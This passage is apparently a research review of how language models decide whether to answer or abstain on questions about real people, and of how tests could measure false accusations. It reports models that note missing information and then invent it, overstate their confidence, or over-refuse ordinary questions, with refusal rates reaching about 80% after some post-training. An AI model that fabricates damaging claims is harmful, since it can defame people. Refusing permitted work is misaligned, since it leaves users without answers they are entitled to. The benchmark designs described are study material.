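*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about what determines whether a model answers a question. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these affect each other. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognize the name and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The reply came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user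 asks the assistant a question.

For the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features that respond to known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To check this explanation, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport for him, in some cases chess. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported that steering could make a model refuse questions about people it recognized or invent details about people it did not.

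The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It replied that it couldn't confidently name one when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that such misfires can happen when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person.

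This puts people who are only partly covered in the training data at particular risk. Suppose the data contains many articles about the appointment of Maud Ellerslade, the invented minister, but none about bribery. When a voter asks about bribes, her name could be familiar enough to suppress "I don't know", and the model would then give an answer that is plausible for a minister accused of corruption. Mayors, radio hosts and law professors are in a similar position, and chatbots have falsely accused people in all three occupations.

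Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, a range that excludes both the most famous and the most obscure subjects. But models can also make damaging errors about completely obscure people. According to his complaint, Holmen was a private citizen when ChatGPT falsely described him as a murderer.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their tracing method gives satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they observed in normal use. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Newer models may also work differently. Still, a developer who trains a probe should make sure it detects more than familiarity. The training examples could include true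 and false accusations against equally famous people, so that recognizing the name doesn't help tell them apart.

### What post-training does to confidence

Pretrained models are often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that, before post-training, the share of a model's sampled answers that had the same meaning was a good guide to accuracy. They suggest that pretraining tends to remove calibration errors because correcting them improves the model's predictions. For example, a model that gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time would predict better if it shifted some of that probability elsewhere. But a model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. When it reasons step by step first, the answer depends on text it hasn't written yet, and they found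 that calibration broke down.

Calibration also broke down after post-training with reinforcement learning, and other researchers have found the same with different measures. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training and the chat format together raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. Post-training accounted for most of the increase in ECE.

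Huang and colleagues' results are more directly relevant to abstention because the researchers used open-ended questions and a high confidence threshold. They gave five open models about 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training, and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Confident answers right before | Confident answers right after |
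|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold, but this was partly because the models became more confident about everything, including their right answers. The last two columns are more useful to a developer setting a threshold. Before post-training, a threshold of 0.95 worked roughly as intended. Afterwards, a tenth to a quarter of the answers above it were wrong. The chat format caused part of the change, but in three pairs of models tested without it, post-training still multiplied confident errors by 4 to 14.

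Post-training may only inflate a model's confidence scores and leave the underlying information intact. Moon's results support this. In four open training recipes, the stage that trains a model on people's preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. After temperature scaling, calibration was about as good as before that stage, and the ranking of answers had barely changed. If this held generally, a developer could correct most of the overconfidence by adjusting a single constant.

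Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, suggests that it doesn't hold for open-ended answers, and an invented criminal conviction is much more like an open-ended answer than a multiple-choice one. Huang and colleagues also tried five fixes that don't require retraining the model, including warnings in the prompt and asking the model to correct itself. None removed more than about 8% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Better calibration may therefore have to come from training. Most of this evidence is from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect in the larger models is uncertain.

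### Why high thresholds are fragile

Small errors in confidence matter far more when the penalty is large. At λ = 99, each percentage point of lost accuracy reduces the score by 1 point per claim, as much as a right answer adds. At λ = 1, it reduces the score by only 0.02 points. The table shows what happens if the model asserts the 700 claims it holds at 99.5% confidence but is right less often than that.

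| Share of the 700 claims that are true | False accusations | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3.5 | +693 | +350 |
| 99% | 7 | +686 | 0 |
| 98% | 14 | +672 | −700 |
| 95% | 35 | +630 | −2,800 |
| 90% | 70 | +560 | −6,300 |

If the claims are right 98% of the time, the model would do better to abstain. But an error of 1.5 percentage points in its confidence on 70% of claims adds only about 0.01 to its expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration. The best-calibrated model in the multiple-choice test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had an ECE of 0.04, so a model with this fault could still look excellent by that measure.

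A developer can check claims above the threshold directly instead of relying on ECE. As calculated earlier, 299 claims without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A model with a 2% error rate would pass this test only about 0.2% of the time. But a model with a 0.5% error rate would pass only 22% of the time, because it would normally make one or two errors in 299 claims. A fairer test would check 2,000 claims and allow up to 12 errors. The model with a 0.5% error rate would then pass about four times in five, and a model with a 1% error rate would still pass less than 5% of the time.

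Only claims above the threshold count toward these totals, and there may be few of them. In Moon's experiment, corrected P(True) exceeded 0.9 on 4% of questions. At that rate, finding 300 claims to check would take about 7,500 questions, and a threshold of 0.99 would presumably take many more.

The checking must also be more accurate than the model. Moon's automatic grader agreed with carefully reviewed labels on 97.1% of a random sample, which is accurate enough to study a threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.99, the grader's mistakes could outnumber the model's. Court records don't entirely solve this, because a checker, like a model, can match a conviction to the wrong Corwin Tashbrook.

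The claims should also concern many different people. If a developer checked 300 claims about ten notorious criminals, mistaking one criminal for someone else could make thirty claims wrong at once, so the sample would provide much less evidence than its size suggests.

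## Do models hold back more when told that errors are costly?

The easiest way to make a model careful in what it says about Corwin Tashbrook would be to tell it how heavily errors are penalized. A developer could add an instruction that a true claim about a person earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a false accusation loses 99. This requires no retraining, and the developer could set a different penalty for each product. A model that followed the instruction would withhold any accusation it was less than 99% confident in.

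Researchers have tried similar instructions on trivia, exam questions and mathematics. In some experiments, leading models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but still answered too often given the size of the penalty. In others, the penalty had almost no effect.

### Stating the penalty

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 4,326 factual questions as before, a set called SimpleQA. They told each model that abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. These credits lead to the same decisions as error penalties (λ) of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the credit for abstaining rose.

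Telling the models the rule also improved their scores. The table shows the average score per question at λ = 1. The last column adds the two-answer check described earlier.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

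At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, even though its instruction was to answer only above 90% confidence.

Models respond much more readily to an instruction to guess than to a warning about errors. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but 1.5% when Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers counted and that it should make its best guess. Its right answers rose from 16% to 22% of questions, and its wrong answers from 21% to 77%. A user who asks for a "best guess" about Tashbrook's criminal record might therefore undo much of a model's ordinary caution.

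Mohamadi and colleagues found that models barely responded to penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science), with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points per wrong answer. In the prompt, they allowed the models to abstain and told them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, those errors subtracted more than 10 points per question on average. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better, and some models became less accurate as the penalty grew. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the penalty has to be part of training.

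Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a similar test called RiskEval on ten models. They used questions from GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and set penalties of up to 100. They also asked each model how confident it was. Stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. But the models' decisions about whether to answer or abstain also stayed flat. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when making that decision made almost no difference.

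### How the wording changes the result

Moon tested the wording used by Kalai and colleagues on the 12 versions of small open models described earlier, at three stages of post-training. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

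A model that already abstains on over 90% of questions has little room to abstain more, but the threshold also had no useful effect without the extra line or on larger models that abstained less.

| Abstention rate | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | 0.5 with extra line | 0.9 with extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
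| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Moon also checked whether a model's decisions on the same question were consistent across thresholds. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.75, it should also decline at 0.9. Without the extra line, models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. A model like that might refuse to say what Tashbrook was convicted of when the developer asks for 75% confidence, then name a crime when the developer asks for 90%.

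Small changes in phrasing had larger effects than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties and 9% when the prompt also asked for a short reply. It was 55% when the prompt gave permission to abstain without mentioning a threshold. Moon also fine-tuned one model to follow stated thresholds. That model answered about 1% of questions at 0.75, but more than 93% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A chatbot operator could easily add such a line for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

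*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asked the model how confident it was, stated the points for each outcome, and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so the best strategy was to answer only when at least 70% confident. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions without these instructions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With them, it answered 56% and got 36% of its answers wrong.

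That is an improvement, and it requires no access to the model's internals. But under the announced rules, those results average about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 a model would have earned by always saying "I don't know".

Zong and colleagues then made the payoffs extreme, in a version of the prompt without the five principles.

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
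|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

The penalty of 100 is the closest to what a developer would want for accusations, but the model withheld no more wrong answers in that row than in the row with a penalty of 1. A large reward for abstaining did change its behavior. Yet even when "I don't know" was worth 40 times as much as a right answer, the model gave about two thirds of the right answers it could have given. It seems to have responded to the general message that abstaining is good, without calculating whether answering or abstaining would score higher.

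This might explain why Moon's models responded so little to the threshold, although the wording from Kalai and colleagues does reward abstention. Moon suggests that whether abstaining is rewarded may matter more than how large the reward is. Telling a model that "I don't know" is a good answer to a question about someone's crimes may be more effective than telling it that a false accusation loses 99 points.

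Simply telling models that they can abstain is unreliable too. Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. Asking for a confidence figure helped prevent models from abstaining too often. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their full prompt, GPT-5 mini went from answering 56% of questions to answering 25%, and it was worse at separating questions it would get wrong from those it would get right.

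### Having confidence, comparing it and acting on it

To follow an instruction about penalties, a model must be able to produce a confidence score that distinguishes true claims from false ones, compare that score with the threshold, and act on the result. An experiment that reports only how often a model abstains can't show which of these abilities is missing.

Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence that models act on their confidence. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions made from SimpleQA, with no way to abstain. They then added a fifth option for abstaining and advised the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time. It was much more likely to abstain when its confidence had been low in the first round, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

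This correlation could have some other cause, such as the difficulty of the question, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened directly in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its internal activity on questions where it was confident and on questions where it wasn't. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions, to raise or lower its confidence. The model abstained on about 28% of questions with no intervention, 7% with the strongest boost to confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest reduction. Further analysis suggested that about two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the real answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

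But a model can act on confidence that poorly predicts whether it is right. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.62, not far above chance. GPT-4o's abstentions weren't very selective either. Offering the fifth option cut its wrong answers from 36% of questions to 13%, but also cut its right answers from 64% to 30%. At λ = 3, GPT-4o would still score below zero.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage, which they varied from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the models didn't apply it accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. At a threshold of 10%, it abstained on 47% of questions, according to Moon. That makes little sense, since a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

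The same instruction barely worked on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The Gemma result therefore comes from a carefully selected prompt, and the first wording a developer tries may work less well.

Moon tested the comparison separately by supplying the confidence figure. Each prompt included the model's own answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, a model should give an answer that is 80% likely to be correct at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. Moon's measure is 1 for a model that applies the threshold perfectly and 0 for one that ignores it, and a model that responds gradually would score about 0.2. The 12 small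 models averaged 0.04, or 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question included, so they had some ability to apply a threshold to a figure they were given. But raising the threshold increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 percentage points, as the earlier table shows. They may not have used their own confidence, or it may have been too uninformative to help.

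Reasoning models sometimes express doubt and then answer anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include over 35,000 unanswerable questions, without stating any penalties for errors. Two reasoning models could be compared with the models they were built from, and they abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes because they had invented the missing detail. Allowing one model more reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. A model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that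 a problem can't be solved, yet fail to abstain.

A developer can have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the model's confidence with the threshold. The model reports its answer and its confidence, and the software blocks the answer if the confidence is too low. When Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the RiskEval results, every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam improved. They divided each score by 1 + λ to compare penalties of different sizes. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

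But all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the models' confidence figures were far too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on those questions, with an expected calibration error of about 0.5. An external threshold can therefore stop a model from making a claim about Tashbrook when it reports low confidence, but it can't help if the model reports 99% confidence in an invented criminal conviction.

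### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much arithmetic the prompt left to the model. Kalai and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence as a percentage. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so a model had to calculate that a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Moon's models were also given the percentage, and it had almost no effect on their behavior.

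The effect also depends on the model. Moon gave four of the small models questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with the same wording Kalai and colleagues used. None of the four abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas leading models generally did. Larger or better-trained models may therefore be more responsive. Size alone isn't enough, though, since the leading models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested hardly reacted to penalties.

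The type of question could account for that difference. Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mostly used problems that a model can work through, and a model that has reasoned its way to a result may tend to give it whatever the penalty. On GSM8K, models are also right so often that abstaining rarely improves their score when penalties are low, although this doesn't explain their behavior on Humanity's Last Exam. A question about a stranger's criminal record is much more like those in SimpleQA and PopQA, which test recall of facts, so the more encouraging results are probably the more relevant ones.

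Multiple-choice questions may encourage abstention because they list it as an option. In the threshold experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, choosing that option also meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is more attractive than giving up. A developer could similarly let the model search court records instead of answering, although none of these experiments tested that.

The timing of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results. Mohamadi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Kalai and colleagues ran their queries in February 2026, so models could have learned to respond to such instructions in between. But Wang and colleagues, who published in January 2026, found little response even though their models included Gemini 3 Flash, from the same generation as the Gemini 3 Pro that Kalai and colleagues used. None of these experiments covers the leading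 models released in the second half of 2026, which may follow such instructions better.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments used accusations against real people. The closest material is probably the social-bias questions that Kirichenko and colleagues included in *AbstentionBench*. Kalai and colleagues quote one in which a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The two suspects are nameless and fictional, so the question tests whether a model relies on a stereotype, not whether it invents wrongdoing by a real person.

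Models might be more cautious about accusations than about trivia, since developers often train them to be careful with sensitive topics. But they might be less cautious when a question already assumes the person did something wrong. Neither possibility follows from the results on SimpleQA or GSM8K.

The experiments also applied the same penalty to every error in a prompt, whereas inventing a conviction should carry a much higher penalty than naming the wrong university. The model would have to notice, in the middle of an answer about Tashbrook's career, that one sentence carries the higher penalty. Lei and colleagues got mixed results when they told models to consider the consequences of an error, which suggests that we can't assume the model will notice.

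Finally, a prompt that works in a test may be unsuitable for a product. Zong and colleagues had the model follow "I don't know" with its best guess in the same reply, so that they could measure whether it had been right to abstain. That is sensible in a trivia experiment, but a reply like this to Tashbrook's client would still include the accusation, as the model's best guess.

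## What has been measured on questions about real people?

Few published tests of language models concern individual people, and fewer deal with false accusations. Most measure how often a model gets ordinary facts wrong, or whether it will describe something that doesn't exist. These tests give a rough idea of how often models invent facts about people, but not of how often the inventions are damaging.

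### Short questions

PersonQA is an OpenAI test that pairs questions about people with publicly available facts. It measures accuracy and hallucination rate, which is how often a model is wrong when it tries to answer (alby13, 2025, *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests*). OpenAI published the results below in its February and April 2025 system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. Anand lists the figures for GPT-4.5 and o4-mini.

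| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's o3 gave more right answers than the older o1 but hallucinated at twice the rate. According to Techzine, OpenAI said that o3 makes more assertions overall, both true and false, but didn't know why.

If the hallucination rate covers only attempted answers, o1 attempted about 56% of the questions and got 9% of all questions wrong, while o3 attempted about 88% and got 29% wrong. With 1 point for a right answer, o1 would outscore o3 if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.6 points, or about 0.7 if the hallucination rate covers all questions. At an error penalty (λ) of 9, all four models would have scored below zero.

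These results are out of date because OpenAI replaced o3 and o4-mini with GPT-5 models in August 2025, and at least one of the replacements abstained far more often. On SimpleQA, which covers many subjects besides people, OpenAI found that o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The share of right answers fell only from 24% to 22%.

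Even with current figures, PersonQA would be a weak guide to how models handle accusations. OpenAI has not released the questions, so outsiders can't tell how many concern misconduct. GPT-4.5's accuracy of 78% also suggests that most of the people covered are fairly well known.

### Biographies checked claim by claim

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests longer answers. A model writes a biography, a second system splits it into single checkable claims, and a checker compares each claim with Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Models made more errors about lesser-known people, which fits the theory of rarely seen facts.

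In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported hallucination rates from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models on this task, with web browsing turned off. A biography with 30 claims would contain about one false claim on average at the lowest rate and about 11 at the highest. On LongFact, a similar test about general topics, no model's rate exceeded 10%, so biographies seem to be unusually hard.

But the score, like selective risk, counts a wrong middle name and an invented conviction as equally bad. Checking against Wikipedia also limits the test to people who have a Wikipedia page, which most people don't.

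A later test, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), left out even more of the obscure subjects. In it, 13 models wrote long answers to questions based on Wikipedia pages. It excluded the less prominent half of its difficulty scale because frequent abstentions would have made hallucinations hard to measure. That is reasonable for its purpose, but developers most need to know whether a model abstains on the obscure subjects it left out.

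### What OpenAI's newer system cards cover

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, describes three sets of difficult prompts: ordinary conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and "high stakes" medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. None of the sets is specifically about people, and OpenAI chose the high-stakes questions because right answers are critical to users.

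OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, tests for hallucination only on conversations that users had flagged. It measures how often the model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, also list flagged conversations as their only hallucination test.

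Users can flag only the errors they notice, and the person accused doesn't see the conversation. A test built from user reports will therefore tend to miss convincing false accusations, and a model could score much better on it without becoming any safer for the people it describes.

### The Apertus defamation test

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) reports a direct test for false accusations. It accompanies Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss research institutions. Before release, testers questioned the models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. One check covered the case of a user who looks up a real person and gets damaging information that is partly wrong.

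The testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the models would invent details of a lawsuit that never happened. For example, a user might ask who Tashbrook is and then how the fraud case against him ended. The testers also looked for biographies of private people that were accurate enough to identify the person but wrong about their life. The complaint about Holmen alleged a similar error, in which correct details surrounded a false murder conviction.

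The models almost always rejected the nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian, the one language in the test with relatively little training data. When the testers asked about private people, the results varied a lot between languages and names, but the vast majority of replies were refusals. The rest carried disclaimers or were too vague to connect with a real person. Xu and colleagues judged these results better than those of other commonly used open models and did not block the release.

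This is encouraging, but hard to judge because the report doesn't give the number of people or prompts the testers tried or the number of replies that failed. It also counts a disclaimer in the model's favor, although a reply with a disclaimer can still contain the accusation.

The refusals may also have little to do with accusations. Xu and colleagues measured over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound harmful but are mostly harmless. The table gives the refusal rate after each stage of post-training.

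| Stage of training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Training on the Apertus charter | 81.5% | Not used |

Some of these prompts should be refused, so Xu and colleagues consider only the trend meaningful, but that trend is steep. A model that refuses so readily would probably also refuse many questions about real lawsuits, and the description of the defamation test mentions no such questions. The developers filtered personal information out of the training data, so the models may know very little about private people.

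The weakness in Serbian extended beyond lawsuits to health advice. When the testers asked questions that assumed some harmful health advice was correct, the models consistently warned against it in the other four languages but not in Serbian. Abstention learned mainly in widely used languages may therefore protect people less in others, and a developer who tests only in English would not discover this.

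### Invented names and little-known real ones

A tester can avoid accusing real people by asking about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues did this in another part of *HalluLens*. They made up about 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by swapping words between real names, and checked them against databases. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and confirmed with a web search that none existed. A model failed if its reply treated the thing as real.

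Bang and colleagues also asked questions that the models should have been able to answer from Wikipedia, which makes the results useful even though none of the names belonged to people and the models date from 2024.

| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
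| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 405B was the best of the 13 models at rejecting invented names, but it also refused more than half of the answerable questions. Claude 3 Sonnet refused just as many answerable questions, yet still accepted most of the invented species and medicines. A model can therefore refuse often without refusing the right questions. Google's Gemma models did well on invented medicines because they refused to give information about any medicine, real or not. Similarly, a model that refused every question about people's criminal records would get a perfect score on a test that used only innocent people.

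Invented names may also be too easy a test. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and used the same question templates for real but little-known ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that little-known items leave some traces in the training data, which encourage the model to guess but are too few for it to guess correctly.

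The study didn't ask about people, and it had only 50 questions in each category. But the finding fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name could suppress "I don't know". If the finding also holds for people, a test that used only invented people would make models look safer than they are.

The main part of *HALLUHARD* contains 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by two more questions from a model playing the user. The tested models had to cite sources. The best of the 17 configurations, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 60% without search. Except in coding, the rate rose as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first reply appeared again later.

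Search helped models cite real sources more than it helped them describe those sources correctly. On the research questions, only 7% of the claims Opus 4.5 made with search had a faulty reference, but about 30% cited a source that didn't support them, which is the kind of error Wolf River alleges.

### How to test for false accusations without spreading them

PersonQA, FActScore, *HalluLens* and *HALLUHARD* count errors without weighting them by the harm they would do. The Apertus test checks for damaging claims, but it doesn't pair the false lawsuits with true ones. None of the five, as published, describes a case in which two people share a name. *HALLUHARD* has longer conversations, but its simulated user asks natural follow-up questions rather than continuing to press for something the model has declined to say.

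A better test could use pairs of real people. One person in each pair would have a conviction recorded in a public court judgment. The other would be a volunteer with no criminal record, matched by occupation, country and how often their name appears online. The tester would ask the same question about both, so a model couldn't do well by refusing every question, trusting familiar names or guessing guilt from occupation. The pairs should include some slightly known people, and the tester should ask in several languages.

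The volunteers would need to agree to the exact wording of the questions, especially those that assume they did something wrong. The tester should keep the names, questions and replies private and publish only the totals. Otherwise the test would put an innocent person's name next to the word "fraud" on the web, where a later model could learn the connection. For the same reason, the tester should either run the models on their own computers or use services that agree not to store the conversations or train on them.

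Mix-ups and reversed roles are easier to test with invented people. The tester could build a small mock search engine with articles about two men named Corwin Tashbrook, an accountant and a builder convicted of theft, and then ask about the accountant. Other articles could describe a whistleblower in a bribery case. These documents could be public, but the tester should first search for the names, as Bang and colleagues did, because an invented name may belong to a real person. Generating new names for each run would stop models from learning the answers.

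Whenever the model abstained, a scripted user would keep pressing for an answer. The user could reword the question, ask for a best guess, insist that everyone knows about the conviction, or offer a link that doesn't open. None of these is new evidence, so the model should continue to abstain. In half of the conversations about people with real convictions, the user would then paste in the court judgment, and the model should report the court's findings. This would test whether the model responds to evidence or abstains regardless of it.

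The tester should score a hedged accusation as an accusation. The penalty for a false accusation should depend on how serious the charge is, but a simple example with a single penalty, λ, shows why the tester should report results at several values of λ. Suppose the test has 500 pairs, and a correct accusation earns 1 point, a false one loses λ points, and silence earns 0.

| Model | True convictions reported | Volunteers falsely accused | Score at λ = 9 | Score at λ = 99 |
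|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 10 | +360 | −540 |
| B | 250 | 1 | +241 | +151 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is better if λ is below about 22, and model B is better above that. Publishing the two counts would let readers apply whatever penalty they think is right.

The share of accusations that are false would be misleading, because half of the people in the test have convictions. In the test, 10 of model A's 460 accusations are false, or about 2%. Suppose users ask about 1,000 accountants, of whom 3% have a conviction. If model A behaves as it did in the test, it will correctly report 27 convictions and falsely accuse about 19 of the 970 innocent accountants. About 42% of its accusations will be false, compared with about 11% of model B's. The most important number is therefore the share of innocent people the model accuses, which the tester can combine with a realistic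 estimate of how many of the people users ask about are guilty.

Replies about volunteers would be fairly simple to grade. The tester has already confirmed that the volunteers have no criminal record, so any claim of a conviction is false, and an automatic grader would only have to detect whether a reply makes an accusation. In *HalluLens*, the automatic grader matched human judgments only about 95% of the time on a similar task, so people should read every reply that the grader flags and a large sample of the others.

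The test would also need more than 500 volunteers. With one false accusation among 500, model B's true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would falsely accuse about 9 of the 970 innocent accountants, not 2. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 volunteers and no false accusations, as with the error-rate guarantees described earlier.

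## How is a model trained to abstain?

Telling a model that errors carry a large penalty makes it abstain more in some experiments but has little effect in others. A developer can instead train the model to abstain, either by showing it examples of abstention or by letting it try replies and scoring abstention higher than errors. Both approaches work to some degree, but a large penalty for errors can teach a model never to answer.

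### Learning "I don't know" from examples

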